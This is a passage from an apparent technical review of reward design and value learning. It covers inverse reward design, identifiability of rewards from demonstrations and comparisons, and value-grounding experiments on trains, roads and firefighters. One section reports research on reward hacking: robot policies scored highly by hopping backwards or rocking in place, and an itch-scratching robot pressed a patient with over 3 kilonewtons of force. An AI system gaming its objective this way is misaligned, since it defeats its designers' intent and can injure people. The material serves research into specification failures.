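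Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a robot that has to reach a target, preferably over dirt and not grass. The designer never thinks of lava, so the reward gives it no penalty, and there is no lava in the test environment. Any penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so all of them remain plausible. The robot's planner takes a sample of plausible rewards and chooses the route with the best worst-case score across them, which keeps the robot off the lava. This worked reliably in simple simulations. It worked less well when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that first sorted the terrain into known types, because the method looks for a weighted sum of the raw sensor readings, and it is hard to match behaviour planned on the sorted terrain with such a sum.

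The planner would also avoid a new kind of terrain even if it were valuable. The designers were simulated, and the model assumes their errors are fairly simple, whereas Booth's participants tended to make the same mistake. Booth's results still support the central assumption, since 83% of participants wrote rewards that worked in the easiest layouts and only 47% wrote ones that worked in the hardest. Inverse reward design could help people whose rewards worked in the easiest layouts but not the hardest, but it would do little for someone whose reward already fails in the situation she tested.

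Later work gets more information from the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has her write a separate reward for each environment and then combines them, so she does not have to find one formula for all of them. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts revised driving rewards over four rounds as the program proposed new environments. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) studied 11 practitioners choosing a reward function on someone else's behalf, using a measure of how well each function agreed with that person's preferences. Comparisons can therefore help test a hand-written model even if nobody uses them to train one.

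### When a language model writes the reward

Language models can now write and revise reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh, compares systems that do this for simulated robots. The language model writes a reward as code, a robot trains on it, and the language model uses the results to improve the code. The benchmark then scores the robot with a separate *reference reward*. This reward is hidden from the language model, but most of the systems use the scores to choose between candidates.

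Policies often earned a high reward without doing the task properly. On walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To rule out an accident of training, the researchers wrote two simple scripts that earned similar scores, one by hopping while facing backwards and one by rocking in place. In another simulation, a robot scratched a patient's itch and scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg. The robot scored poorly on a separate reward for human preferences.

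Only two people rated the policies, and both were among the paper's authors, but few people would call rocking in place natural walking. DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to misspecification of the task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. If that is right, better algorithms will not fix it. The 2026 paper suggests that better algorithms may even widen the gap between what scores well and what was intended, unless the objective or the feedback specifies how the robot should do the task.

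### What learners also write by hand

Defenders of hand-written models can reply that learning a value model involves many of the same decisions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people combine values in a weighted sum with no negative weights. Before they can fit a model, someone also has to choose the value labels, the features that describe each option, the questions to ask and the experts who will answer them. In the train-route study, the researchers wrote the rules that generated the answers about each value. Ziebart and colleagues chose 22 road features for their taxi drivers. In the Dutch consultation, residents could distribute their points as they liked, but only among the six options they were given.

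Learned models can therefore also miss a value, such as a dislike of noise, just as they would miss the traveller's fear of heavy traffic. A proxy can replace a value in the same way, for example when a survey designer describes comfort to respondents as having few changes.

Learning protects against the unit error. If the engineer halves the sustainability scores and refits the weights to the traveller's choices, the weight on sustainability will double relative to efficiency, and the recommendation will stay the same. With enough varied answers, fitting can also correct an expert's bad guess about how much a value matters. But it cannot correct a choice that limited what the data could record. Such choices may also be harder to find in a learned model, because they are spread across the questionnaire, the list of inputs and the training code. A passenger who sees only her final weights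 for efficiency and comfort cannot tell that someone left noise off the list.

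## What comparisons and demonstrations each determine

A person chooses repeatedly among three options, a, b and c, and always picks a. She must like a at least as much as the other two, but her choices don't show whether she prefers b or c. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for a, b and c fit her behaviour, and so do 3, 1 and 2. A single comparison of b with c would show which she prefers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use this example to explain why they learn the grounding from comparisons instead of behaviour. If a becomes unavailable, a system that has only watched her choose has to guess between b and c.

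Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions under which a given behaviour is optimal. The set always includes the reward that gives every option the same score, since any choice is then as good as any other. Multiplying all the rewards by 5 also leaves the same behaviour optimal, as Martin notes in the university lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Methods that infer rewards from behaviour therefore have to add assumptions. The maximum-entropy method, for example, assumes a particular pattern of noise in people's choices. Such assumptions narrow the set of possible rewards without adding evidence about the person.

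A fixed grounding narrows the set much further. If the efficiency and sustainability scores of routes 1 and 2 are already known, only the traveller's weights remain to be found. But if she only ever chooses between those two routes and always takes route 2, her weight on efficiency could be anything from 0 to about 0.73. Trips elsewhere in the city, with different trade-offs, would narrow that range.

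### What unlimited data would leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies, for each kind of data, the changes to a reward function that would leave the data exactly the same. No amount of that data can distinguish two rewards that differ only by such a change.

One such change is *potential shaping*. Suppose every stretch of road that enters the city centre gains 5 points and every stretch that leaves it loses 5. A trip that starts and ends outside the centre keeps the same total whatever its route (ignoring any discount for later steps). We therefore cannot tell from a log of such trips, or from comparisons between them, whether a driver enjoys entering the centre and hates leaving it or is indifferent to both. This is harmless for choosing routes, since the best route is the same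 in both cases.

Another change to the reward leaves behaviour the same at first but can lead to bad choices when the probabilities of outcomes change. Suppose a certain turn leads to a clear road half the time and to a traffic jam the other half. Rewards of −1 for the clear road and −3 for the jam average −2, and so do rewards of −2 for each. A driver who maximises her average reward behaves the same way under both, so we cannot tell from her behaviour how much she dislikes the jam. If roadworks then raise the chance of a jam to 90%, the averages become −2.8 and −2.0, and the best route may depend on which reward is hers. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the probabilities of an action's results change in this way, the reward inferred from earlier behaviour could give the action any average value.

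This weakens one of the main arguments for inferring a reward instead of cloning behaviour, that a reward can be carried over to changed conditions. Comparisons do better because someone can compare a trip that ended in the jam with one that did not. But the result applies only to rewards that depend on where an action happens to lead. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use rewards that depend only on the state and the action, so this ambiguity does not arise.

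The table gives the main results. All four kinds of data also leave open the rewards of steps that nobody can reach.

| Data, in unlimited supply | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Behaviour that is always optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions best wherever the person goes |
| Behaviour with noise of a known form | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its possible results |
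| Comparisons of whole trips, with noise of a known form | Potential shaping |
| Comparisons of whole trips, without noise | Potential shaping, the overall scale and possibly more |

Skalse and colleagues assume that a person behaving optimally sometimes takes each of several equally good actions. This rules out the constant reward in the opening example, because someone indifferent among a, b and c would occasionally pick b.

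Noise in people's choices makes both demonstrations and comparisons more informative. If the person in the opening example picks option a 80% of the time, b 15% and c 5%, the odds of b over c are 3 to 1. Under the usual noise model, this means she values b more than c by ln 3, or about 1.1, even though she never compared the two directly. Comparisons also show the size of a difference when her answers vary, but give only an order when they never do. This advantage depends entirely on the noise having the assumed form, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human behaviour is unlikely to match it exactly.

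A ranking of outcomes may not be enough to choose an action, because it does not show how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a traveller prefers a fast trip to a normal one and a normal trip to a slow one. Values of (10, 9, 0) and (10, 1, 0) for fast, normal and slow trips both fit her answers. She can take a road where the trip is always normal, or one where it is fast half the time and slow the other half. The second road is worth 5 on average under either set of values, so she should take the first if a normal trip is worth 9 and the second if it is worth 1. Noise-free comparisons of trips cannot determine which set of values is right, however many she answers.

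Asking about the gamble itself would help. If she is indifferent between a guaranteed normal trip and a 90% chance of a fast one (with a 10% chance of a slow one), the value she places on the normal trip is nine tenths of the way from the slow trip's value to the fast trip's. Economists have long measured utility this way, and Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of gambles over trips determine the reward up to its scale and potential shaping. These questions are harder to answer, though, because people have to think about probabilities as well as trips.

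Observing optimal behaviour is enough, by definition, for a system that only has to act as well as the person in an unchanged environment, although it leaves more about the person's values undetermined than almost any other kind of data. The case for comparisons is stronger when the system has to rank poor options, cope with changed conditions or report what the person values. Skalse and colleagues also show that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity if each determines something that the other doesn't. They add that most kinds leave much the same things undetermined in a fixed environment, so observing people in several environments may be more useful.

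### Gaps depend on the noise

Even when the frequencies are known exactly, they measure gaps only relative to the noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from a more general model in which the probability of an answer depends on the gap divided by the scale of the noise. A gap of 1 with a noise scale of 1 and a gap of 2 with a noise scale of 2 both give a probability of 73%. The Bradley-Terry model sets the noise scale to 1, which is a choice of units.

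The choice is harmless when fitting one utility function, but it can make the weights on several named values misleading. Suppose route A beats route B by the same real amount on efficiency and on comfort. Travel times are easy to compare, so 95% of answers call A more efficient, but comfort is harder to judge, so only 73% call A more comfortable. The fitted gaps are then about 3 for efficiency and 1 for comfort. A traveller who cares equally about both would get fitted weights of 0.25 for efficiency and 0.75 for comfort, because the smaller weight on efficiency offsets its larger gap. The model would predict her choices correctly, but a reader could wrongly conclude from the weights that she cares three times as much about comfort as about efficiency.

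The questions about each value cannot determine this, because none of them compares a gain in comfort with a gain in efficiency. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a similar limit in chatbot training. If people compare poems only with other poems, we can't reliably use the scores to rank a poem against another kind of text. Overall choices do trade one value against another, but they determine only the product of each value's weight and scale.

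High agreement is also a poor measure of importance. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) compares two cases in which nearly everyone would choose the same answer. The rejected answer differs only by an obvious spelling mistake in one case and contains dangerous medical advice in the other. The Bradley-Terry model treats both improvements as equally large because people agree on them equally often. Most preference datasets contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, so even the rate of agreement is usually unknown. The paper also reports that fitted Bradley-Terry scores did poorly at predicting how strongly annotators preferred one answer when asked directly.

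People may also answer without looking closely. In the model of *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), an answer depends on the difference in reward, how attentive the person is, and a default habit, such as choosing whatever looks familiar. Suppose 73% of passengers choose one train, which corresponds to a fitted gap of 1. They might have considered the question fully and found a gap of 1, considered a gap of 2 with half as much attention, or seen no difference and picked the line they usually take. The paper proves that no reward model design can separate these explanations without further restrictions. A consistent habit is especially hard to notice because it fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, and the program learns it as part of the reward.

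If attention varies from question to question, usually no set of utilities fits the frequencies exactly. Pukdee and colleagues show that the program then learns the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real answer frequencies, weighting each pair by how often people compared it. In the earlier 80–70–60 example, with ten answers on each pair, the fitted probability of A over B was 67%. If 100 people compare A with C instead of ten, and 60 of them favour A, that probability falls to 61%. The answer frequencies are the same in both cases, so the drop comes only from the researchers asking one question more often.

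### Three propositions about graded answers

In their 2026 study of sequential decisions, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues try to avoid the dependence on noise by asking how much better one trip serves a value than another, not only which trip serves it better. Each answer is a number y between 0 and 1, computed by putting the two trips' true scores on that value into the Bradley-Terry formula, so y measures the degree of preference instead of the probability of an answer. For example, 0.57 means that the first trip scores about 0.3 higher on the value.

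The first of the paper's three propositions concerns one value at a time. The loss on each answer is lowest when the model's prediction equals y, which happens when the learned difference between two trips' scores equals the true difference. If a chain of comparisons connects all the trips, every learned score differs from the true score by the same constant. The proposition assumes that the network can represent the true function and that training finds the minimum, and it covers only the trips in the data.

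The second proposition says when a learned grounding is good enough for any set of weights. Suppose the true scores on two values are E and S, and the learned scores are bE + k and bS + m, where b is positive. With weights w and v, the learned total is

w(bE + k) + v(bS + m) = b(wE + vS) + (wk + vm)

The last bracket is the same for every trip, and multiplying by b does not change the order, so the learned totals rank trips exactly as the true ones do. Each value can have its own constant, but all must share the same b. If b were 1 for efficiency and 0.5 for sustainability, the totals would contain the unit error that reversed the recommendation between routes 1 and 2.

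The third proposition concerns the number of trips needed. If the true function is a weighted sum of p features, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trips can determine it completely. The same algebra works for the traveller's overall utility, which is easier to follow because its coefficients of 2 and 1 are already known. Take routes 1 and 2 and the third route from earlier, with scores of (−1.8, −2.0), (−2.1, −1.2) and (−1.5, −2.5) on time and fuel. Her true utilities are −5.6, −5.4 and −5.5. She would answer 0.45 for route 1 against route 2, and 0.525 for route 3 against route 1. These give gaps of −0.2 and 0.1, so the unknown coefficients t and f must satisfy

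0.3t − 0.8f = −0.2

0.3t − 0.5f = 0.1

Subtracting gives f = 1, and then t = 2, so two graded answers are enough to determine her coefficients exactly. If she had said only which route was better, her answers to the same two questions would have shown only that the ratio of her time coefficient to her fuel coefficient was between 1.67 and 2.67. "Well-chosen" means that the three routes do not lie on a straight line when plotted by their two scores. If they did, the second equation would add no information to the first.

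The example also shows that the method needs precise answers. If she rounds 0.525 to 0.5, the coefficients become 1.11 and 0.67, a ratio of 1.67 instead of 2. Few people could say whether a route is better to a degree of 0.525 or 0.5. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues recognise that such precise answers may not be available, and suggest asking people to rate both trips on a scale and using the ratings in the formula instead of the true scores. Ratings of 4 and 3 give y = 0.73, and ratings of 5 and 1 give 0.98.

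This brings back the numerical scores that comparisons were supposed to avoid, along with their usual problems. It also does not guarantee a common b, which requires one point of comfort to mean as much as one point of sustainability. If raters use the whole scale for comfort but put nearly every trip between 3 and 4 for sustainability, the gaps in comfort will be larger whether or not the trips differ more in comfort. The propositions are correct, but they depend on answers that already contain a common scale. Another suggestion is to learn what a value means to a whole society by combining many people's binary answers to approximate y. If y is simply the share of people who chose each trip, it measures agreement, and the objection about spelling mistakes and medical advice applies again.

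### Firefighters and the roads of Shanghai

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations with no human participants. A program calculated the graded answers from reward functions the researchers had specified, and other programs acted as the agents whose weights the method was meant to infer.

In the first simulation, a firefighter deals with a fire in a tall building by choosing among actions such as evacuating people, containing the fire or preparing equipment. Each of the 1,200 possible states records details such as the fire's intensity and the firefighter's health. The two values are *professionalism*, meaning good firefighting practice, and *proximity*, meaning saving as many lives as possible whatever the consequences. Containing a fire scores 0.8 for professionalism and 0.2 for proximity. Evacuating people normally scores 1 for proximity, but its professionalism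 score falls by 0.2 with each step up in the fire's intensity.

The printed formula also rates evacuation as less professional when the firefighter knows the building well, but the text describes it as less professional when little is known. This is probably a slip. It does not affect the results, because the network only had to learn whatever formula generated the answers.

For each value, the network received 10,000 comparisons drawn from 9,000 sequences of up to 50 actions. The agents that produced these sequences acted at random 80% of the time, so the data included many examples of poor firefighting. The researchers combined the learned scores using six sets of weights and checked 1,000 random pairs for each set. The learned grounding matched the true one on 98.7% to 99.5% of pairs, with differences of less than 0.04 counted as ties.

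The second simulation uses part of the Shanghai road network, with 714 road segments and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. With 7,000 comparisons per value, the learned grounding ordered 100% of test pairs correctly for all ten sets of weights. This task was much easier because the network's inputs were fuel use, discomfort and travel time, and each value's true score was the negative of one of these. According to the third proposition, four well-chosen trips could have been enough.

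The networks' design also helped with the common scale. In the firefighter simulation, the network could only produce scores between −1 and 1, the range of the true rewards. In the road simulation, the researchers first rescaled the three inputs to similar ranges, and the network could only take a weighted average of them. These results show that the method works when the scale is supplied, but they provide little evidence about whether it can find the scale for real values, which have no known range.

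### Different weights, same routes

In the second stage, the researchers used the learned grounding to infer each agent's weights from its behaviour. They gave the algorithm each agent's exact policy instead of a sample of its trips, which is equivalent to an unlimited log of trips.

This recovered the firefighters' weights almost exactly. For an agent with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the learned weights were 0.401 and 0.601, and no weight was off by more than about 0.002. The results for the road network were less accurate. The table shows five of the ten agents, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency. It also gives the share of 1,000 random pairs of trips on which the learned model agreed with the agent's true preferences.

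| True weights | Learned weights | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.409, 0.017, 0.574 | 98.1% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |

The agent in the first row gives no weight to sustainability, but the method assigns it a weight of about 15%. The learned policy still matched the agent's behaviour with zero error, apart from ties between equally good routes, so more trips of the same kind would not have corrected the weights.

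Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the errors to a correlation between values. Fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together across the network, so a driver who wants to save time will usually save fuel as well, and several combinations of weights lead to the same routes. The full results support this explanation. For nine of the ten agents, the combined weight on sustainability and efficiency was within 0.03 of the true value, even where the split between them was far from correct. For the agent in the first row, the combined weight was about 0.60 instead of 0.67, with the difference going to comfort.

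The agents' consistency probably contributed too. The road agents always took their best route, whereas the simulated firefighters chose each action with a probability that depended on the reward they expected from it. How often a firefighter took the second-best action therefore shows how much worse it was, as in the example with odds of 3 to 1. If the road agents had chosen with the same kind of noise, even a small difference between fuel and time would have changed how often they took each route, and the change would have been visible in an unlimited log.

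The algorithm learned only from the agents' best behaviour, yet it correctly predicted the order of at least 95% of random pairs, most of which included poor trips. This result differs from the example with a, b and c because each option there could have any utility, whereas here the grounding fixed every trip's score on each value. The agent's best routes therefore limited the possible weights, and the weights determined how the other trips compared.

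The weights are much less reliable as a description of someone's priorities. A city that inferred them from GPS logs might report that drivers care about the environment when they only want to get home quickly. The error would also affect recommendations if fuel and time were no longer correlated. Suppose a new road saves one unit of time, uses 3.5 more units of fuel and is equally comfortable. The agent in the first row would gain 0.67 by taking it. With the learned weights, the gain from time is 0.447 and the loss from fuel is 3.5 × 0.148, or 0.518, so the system would advise against the road.

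One question about that road could expose the error. This is probably the strongest advantage of comparisons here, and it depends on being free to choose the alternatives. Comparisons of ordinary trips from the same network would have much the same problem as the logs. Behaviour could also separate the two weights if some drivers used a network where the fastest roads burned the most fuel.

The simulations also satisfied the method's main assumptions. Every agent had the same grounding, combined its values by a weighted sum and acted on them, and every graded answer was exact. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is unclear how far the results apply to real data, and they have yet to test sequential decisions with real people. They think graded answers from experts will be scarce and records of behaviour fairly easy to collect, which would favour their approach of learning the grounding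 from comparisons and the weights from behaviour. The road experiment suggests also adding at least a few comparisons to the second stage, aimed at values that usually go together.

### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Asking people to rank demonstrations combines the two kinds of data. Suppose a learner driver records three trips of 40, 35 and 30 minutes and ranks the shortest one best. A clone would drive about as well as she does on a typical trip. A program that fits a reward to the ranking can learn that shorter is better, then look for a 25-minute route she never found. A ranking also gives the result of every pairwise comparison between the recorded trips, so it adds a lot of information for little effort.

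*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked, imperfect demonstrations. A reinforcement learning system then practises to maximise that reward. On Atari video games and other tasks, the resulting systems outperformed both the demonstrator and the leading cloning and inverse reinforcement learning methods of the time. Brown, Goo and colleagues believed T-REX was the first inverse reinforcement learning method to outperform the demonstrator by a wide margin on such complex tasks without extra knowledge, such as which features are good or bad.

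T-REX also worked when the ranking contained a modest number of mistakes. It could spare people the work of ranking by assuming that a learner's later attempts were generally better than its earlier ones. This works only if the learner is getting better at what people want.

In the 2026 firefighter and road experiments, networks learned each value from comparisons of mostly random behaviour, which gave them evidence about bad options that expert demonstrations would have lacked. *ResponseRank* adds information about the strength of each preference, so that a reward model can estimate how much better one option is than another from less data.

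Doing better than the demonstrator still requires extrapolating beyond the data. The driver's ranking of 40-, 35- and 30-minute trips fits a reward that keeps rising as trips get shorter. It fits equally well with a reward that peaks at 25 minutes because anything faster would require speeding. To find out which is right, someone would have to ask her about a 20-minute trip.

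## Whether the labels keep their meaning, and what they cost in accuracy

In a simulation, researchers can compare a learned comfort function with the true one because they wrote the true one. Nobody has a true comfort function for real passengers, so a function labeled "comfort" could still respond to the fare. The Swiss train-route study by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues is a useful test because it uses real choices. It also measures how much accuracy is lost by using the labels.

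The study's 3,492 choices, nine from each of 388 people, come from a 2002 report on tilting trains. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumed that the values guiding these choices were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

### What three labels cost

The researchers fitted a single value system to everybody in four ways, which differ in how they treated the labels.

| Treatment of the labels | Representativeness | Choices reproduced out of nine | Coherence (time, cost, comfort) |
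|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.964 | 8.7 | about 0.5 or below for each |
| Loosely enforced | 0.895 | 8.1 | 0.64, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Fully enforced, meanings and weights learned together | 0.807 | 7.3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Fully enforced, meanings learned first | 0.750 | 6.8 | 1, 1, 1 |

In the first row, the program fitted an ordinary Bradley-Terry utility to the choices alone, and its three functions matched the labels no better than a coin flip. In the second row, the program kept the multipliers at their low starting value.

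At face value, full enforcement lowers accuracy by about 16 percentage points, or 1.4 choices out of nine. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that people's utilities are too complex for a weighted sum of easily understood values to represent.

Overfitting could also explain much of the gap. The paper and its supplement describe no held-out choices, so all four figures appear to measure how well the program fits the answers it trained on. The three networks have roughly 2,700 adjustable parameters in total, not far short of the number of answers. Because each person compared different pairs of trips, the program rarely if ever had to fit opposite answers to the same question. It could fit the opposite tastes of a business traveller and a shopper by giving quite different utilities to slightly different routes. This would help explain how one utility function could reproduce 96% of the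 choices of 388 people who, according to the paper, want different things.

Full enforcement leaves much less room for this, because the time and cost functions have to rank every pair by the rule. The labels might therefore lower accuracy on new choices by much less than 16 points, or not at all. A fairer test would train on seven of each person's choices and predict the other two.

Some of the loss in accuracy also seems to come from giving everybody the same weights. Loosening the labels raised representativeness from 0.807 to 0.895 with a single group, but only from 0.845 to 0.864 with three groups that had different weights. The paper doesn't report variation between runs for the loosened versions, so these figures are less certain than the others. Still, it makes sense that a program with only one set of weights would distort the meaning of "time" to fit people who disagree about how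 much time matters.

### Why comfort got nearly all the weight

With the labels fully enforced, the single value system put 0.99 of its weight on comfort and almost none on time or cost. Taken literally, these weights would mean that Swiss train passengers barely care about ticket prices or travel time, which seems unlikely.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that a gap in the definition of comfort shaped the comfort function. The definition gave no ranking for the 28% of pairs in which neither route had both fewer changes and a shorter headway (the interval between trains), so either ranking was allowed. The definitions of time and cost had no comparable gap. Because the comfort network also received the travel time and the fare, it could use the unranked pairs to fit a preference for fast or cheap trains.

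By the published figures, the open pairs can account for only part of the model's 80.7% accuracy. Because comfort has nearly all the weight, the model predicts that people will take whichever route it rates as more comfortable. Even if it was right about all the open pairs, which make up 28% of the total, it had to be right about 73% of the others to reach 80.7% overall (52.7 of the remaining 72 percentage points). If it only guessed on the open pairs, it had to be right about 93% of the others. So when one route had both fewer changes and more frequent trains, travellers took it at least 73% of the time.

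Comfort as the researchers defined it therefore does predict choices, so the label is at least partly accurate. But the weight of 0.99 combines that effect with whatever the function learned from the open pairs. Training would tend to favour the label with the loosest definition, regardless of how much passengers care about comfort. Retraining the comfort network on changes and headway alone would be a simple check, but the paper does not report one. If representativeness stayed near 0.807, that would show that fare and travel time had contributed little to the comfort score.

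### Three groups of travellers

The researchers judged three groups to be the best compromise between representing individuals well and keeping the groups distinct. The results below are averages over ten runs.

| Group led by | People | Weights (time, cost, comfort) | Representativeness | On business trips | On shopping trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 0.865 | 6% | 9% |
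| Time | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 0.797 | 23% | 3% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 0.816 | 3% | 16% |
| Everyone | 388 | – | 0.845 | 9% | 8% |

Trip purposes provide the study's best evidence that its labels describe something real, because the program was not given them and so could not have fitted them. Business travellers are more than twice as common in the time group as in the sample, which is plausible because an employer usually pays for a business trip. Shoppers are about twice as common in the cost group. People in that group also had incomes about 9% below average, and fewer of them had a car available.

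The shopping pattern, however, is based on few people. The cost group contains about six shoppers, and a random group of 38 would contain about three. The business pattern is better supported, with about 20 business travellers in the time group instead of the expected eight. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report that the pattern was consistent across runs. But every run used the same 388 people, so this shows that the training is stable without showing that the pattern would reappear with other travellers.

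The match also supports the time and cost labels more than the comfort label. The comfort group makes up two thirds of the sample, so it could hardly differ much from the average, and its main difference is having fewer business travellers. Time and cost had exact definitions from the start, so their meaning was never much in doubt.

### Who decided what comfort means

In this study, a coherence of 1 is weak evidence that each function measures what its label names, because the researchers used rules to generate the answers about each value instead of asking passengers. For the value "time", a network could get a perfect score by learning only that a lower number is better for one of its four inputs.

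Passengers might have given different answers. Someone who plans ahead may not care how often trains run, but may hate changing trains. Someone else may count a long headway as wasted time rather than discomfort. If the researchers had put headway under time efficiency, some of the weight on comfort might have moved to time even though passengers' preferences were the same.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues defined comfort differently for trains and for their simulation of the Shanghai roads. The train rule ignores speed, so a fast direct train with frequent departures counts as very comfortable. The road simulation scored faster roads as less comfortable, so comfort meant driving slowly and worked against efficiency almost by design. Simulated drivers who chose routes only for comfort did 13% worse on travel time than those who chose only for efficiency.

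Each definition is defensible in its own setting, and the theory allows a label to have different groundings in different domains. But the shared name can mislead people who use the weights. For example, if a travel app took a passenger's weight of 0.7 on comfort from her train trips and applied it to her driving, it would give her slow roads because she dislikes changing trains.

The obvious improvement would be to ask people. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* combines comparisons of whole examples with comparisons of their individual features. In its foraging example, a person who prefers a mushroom for its colour and shape implies that she may not care about its weight. Researchers could similarly ask passengers which of two trains is more comfortable and which features make it so. In the Swiss study, asking one question per value for each pair would have required 27 more answers from each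 person. Even a small sample of such answers would show whether "fewer changes and a shorter headway" is roughly what passengers mean by comfort.

### Leakage

Researchers have found the same problem in *concept bottleneck models*, which are networks that first predict named concepts from an input and then predict the final answer from those concepts alone. The train model has this structure, with the three values as concepts and the traveller's choice as the answer. *Leakage* is information in a concept's score that does not belong to that concept.

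*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested a model that classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "this is a 3" and "this is a 4", after removing every 3 and 4 from the data. Neither concept was ever true, but the model still got about 69% of the answers right, compared with about 50% for guessing. This is possible because the concept scores are probabilities. The network might give a 7 a 2% chance of being a 3 and an 8 a 5% chance, and the final layer can learn to use that difference.

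*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that even accurate concepts can carry information unrelated to their meaning. Coherence is an especially weak safeguard against this because it checks only the order of two scores. Suppose the rule makes one train more comfortable than another. A comfort function could score that train 2 points higher when the fares are equal but only 0.2 points higher when it costs more. Coherence would be perfect in both cases, but the comfort score would partly reflect the fare and could change the predicted choice once the program added it to the other scores.

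*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses the term *inter-concept leakage* for cases like this example, where one concept's score contains information about another. *Task leakage* means that a score contains information about the final answer that the concept itself does not. A comfort function that had simply learned which trains are popular would have task leakage.

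One way to measure the problem is to compare a model's accuracy with the best anyone could achieve from the true concepts alone. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) counts any accuracy above that level as leakage. For the trains, this would mean comparing the learned model's accuracy with the best possible from the defined values alone. That would require a definition of comfort that also covers the 28% of pairs the researchers left open.

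Leakage also undermines one of the main practical reasons for having labels, which is that an engineer can correct them. If she replaces a wrong comfort score with the right one, she also deletes the extra information that the rest of the model relied on. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that such corrections can lower accuracy.

There are two common remedies, and both have drawbacks. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses a "hard" version in which only yes-or-no concepts reach the final layer. This removes a lot of leakage, but in the train example it would also remove the difference between saving one minute and saving forty. The other remedy is a *side channel*, an extra path for information that the concepts leave out. A fourth, unnamed function could capture whatever time, cost and comfort miss, and its influence would show how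 much of people's behaviour the labels fail to explain. However, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* treats side channels as another source of leakage, and a program with one might not use the named values at all.

### Named attributes in chatbot data

Developers have far more preference data about chatbot replies than about trains, and researchers have tested there whether names predict judgements on unseen pairs.

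Some reward models score a fixed list of attributes. ArmoRM (2024) learns such scores and combines them, adjusting how much each one counts. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) object that some of ArmoRM's attributes repeat one another, that its ratings are unevenly spread across datasets, and that nobody evaluated the attribute scores themselves. Their model resembles the train model. It has ten attributes, including helpfulness, honesty and verbosity, and learns each from comparisons of two replies on that attribute. The overall reward is a sum of the attribute scores, weighted according to the user's request.

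GPT-4o answered the questions about attributes, so this study too shows little about what people mean by honesty. Laguna and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which attribute questions to ask. The best one improved the attribute scores much faster than choosing at random, but the model predicted overall preferences about equally well with all of them. Improving the attribute scores therefore did not make the predictions less accurate. It also means that a model can predict preferences well while its attribute scores are poor, so good predictions are not evidence that the labels are right.

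Other methods extract names for values from the data instead of starting with a list. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues give a language model pairs of replies and the annotator's choice in each, and ask it for principles that would explain the choices, such as "select the more polite output". The program merges similar principles, tests each one against the data and keeps those that help. A language model then uses the resulting list, called a constitution, to judge new pairs.

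A language model might judge the pairs well using its default preferences rather than the listed principles. Findeis and colleagues tested for this by reversing all the human judgements in a dataset, extracting principles from 65 pairs and testing them on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed judgements without the principles and 66% with them, so the principles conveyed information that applied to unseen pairs. With the same principles, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance, so the result also depends on which model uses them.

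Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, repeated the exercise with three datasets and six language models. On held-out pairs, a language model using the principles matched 64.5% of the human judgements, and an improved way of finding principles raised this to 65.5%. A simple majority vote among the original principles matched 69.5% of the judgements in the training data but only 60.7% in the held-out data. Choosing about 30 principles to fit the data was enough to produce this gap of nearly nine points. The unlabelled train model had thousands of parameters to fit, so its accuracy on held-out data could easily be at least that far below its 96.4%.

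Clifford and colleagues also found that the wording of a principle does not settle its meaning. When two language models agreed that a principle applied to a pair, they agreed only about 73% of the time on which reply it favoured. A single model agreed with itself about 80% of the time when it repeated the task. With the same list of principles, a language model and a majority vote reached the same overall verdict on 73% of pairs. The language model can fill gaps in the list with its own criteria, and some of the accuracy then comes from the model rather than the principles. This is much like the comfort function's use of the open pairs.

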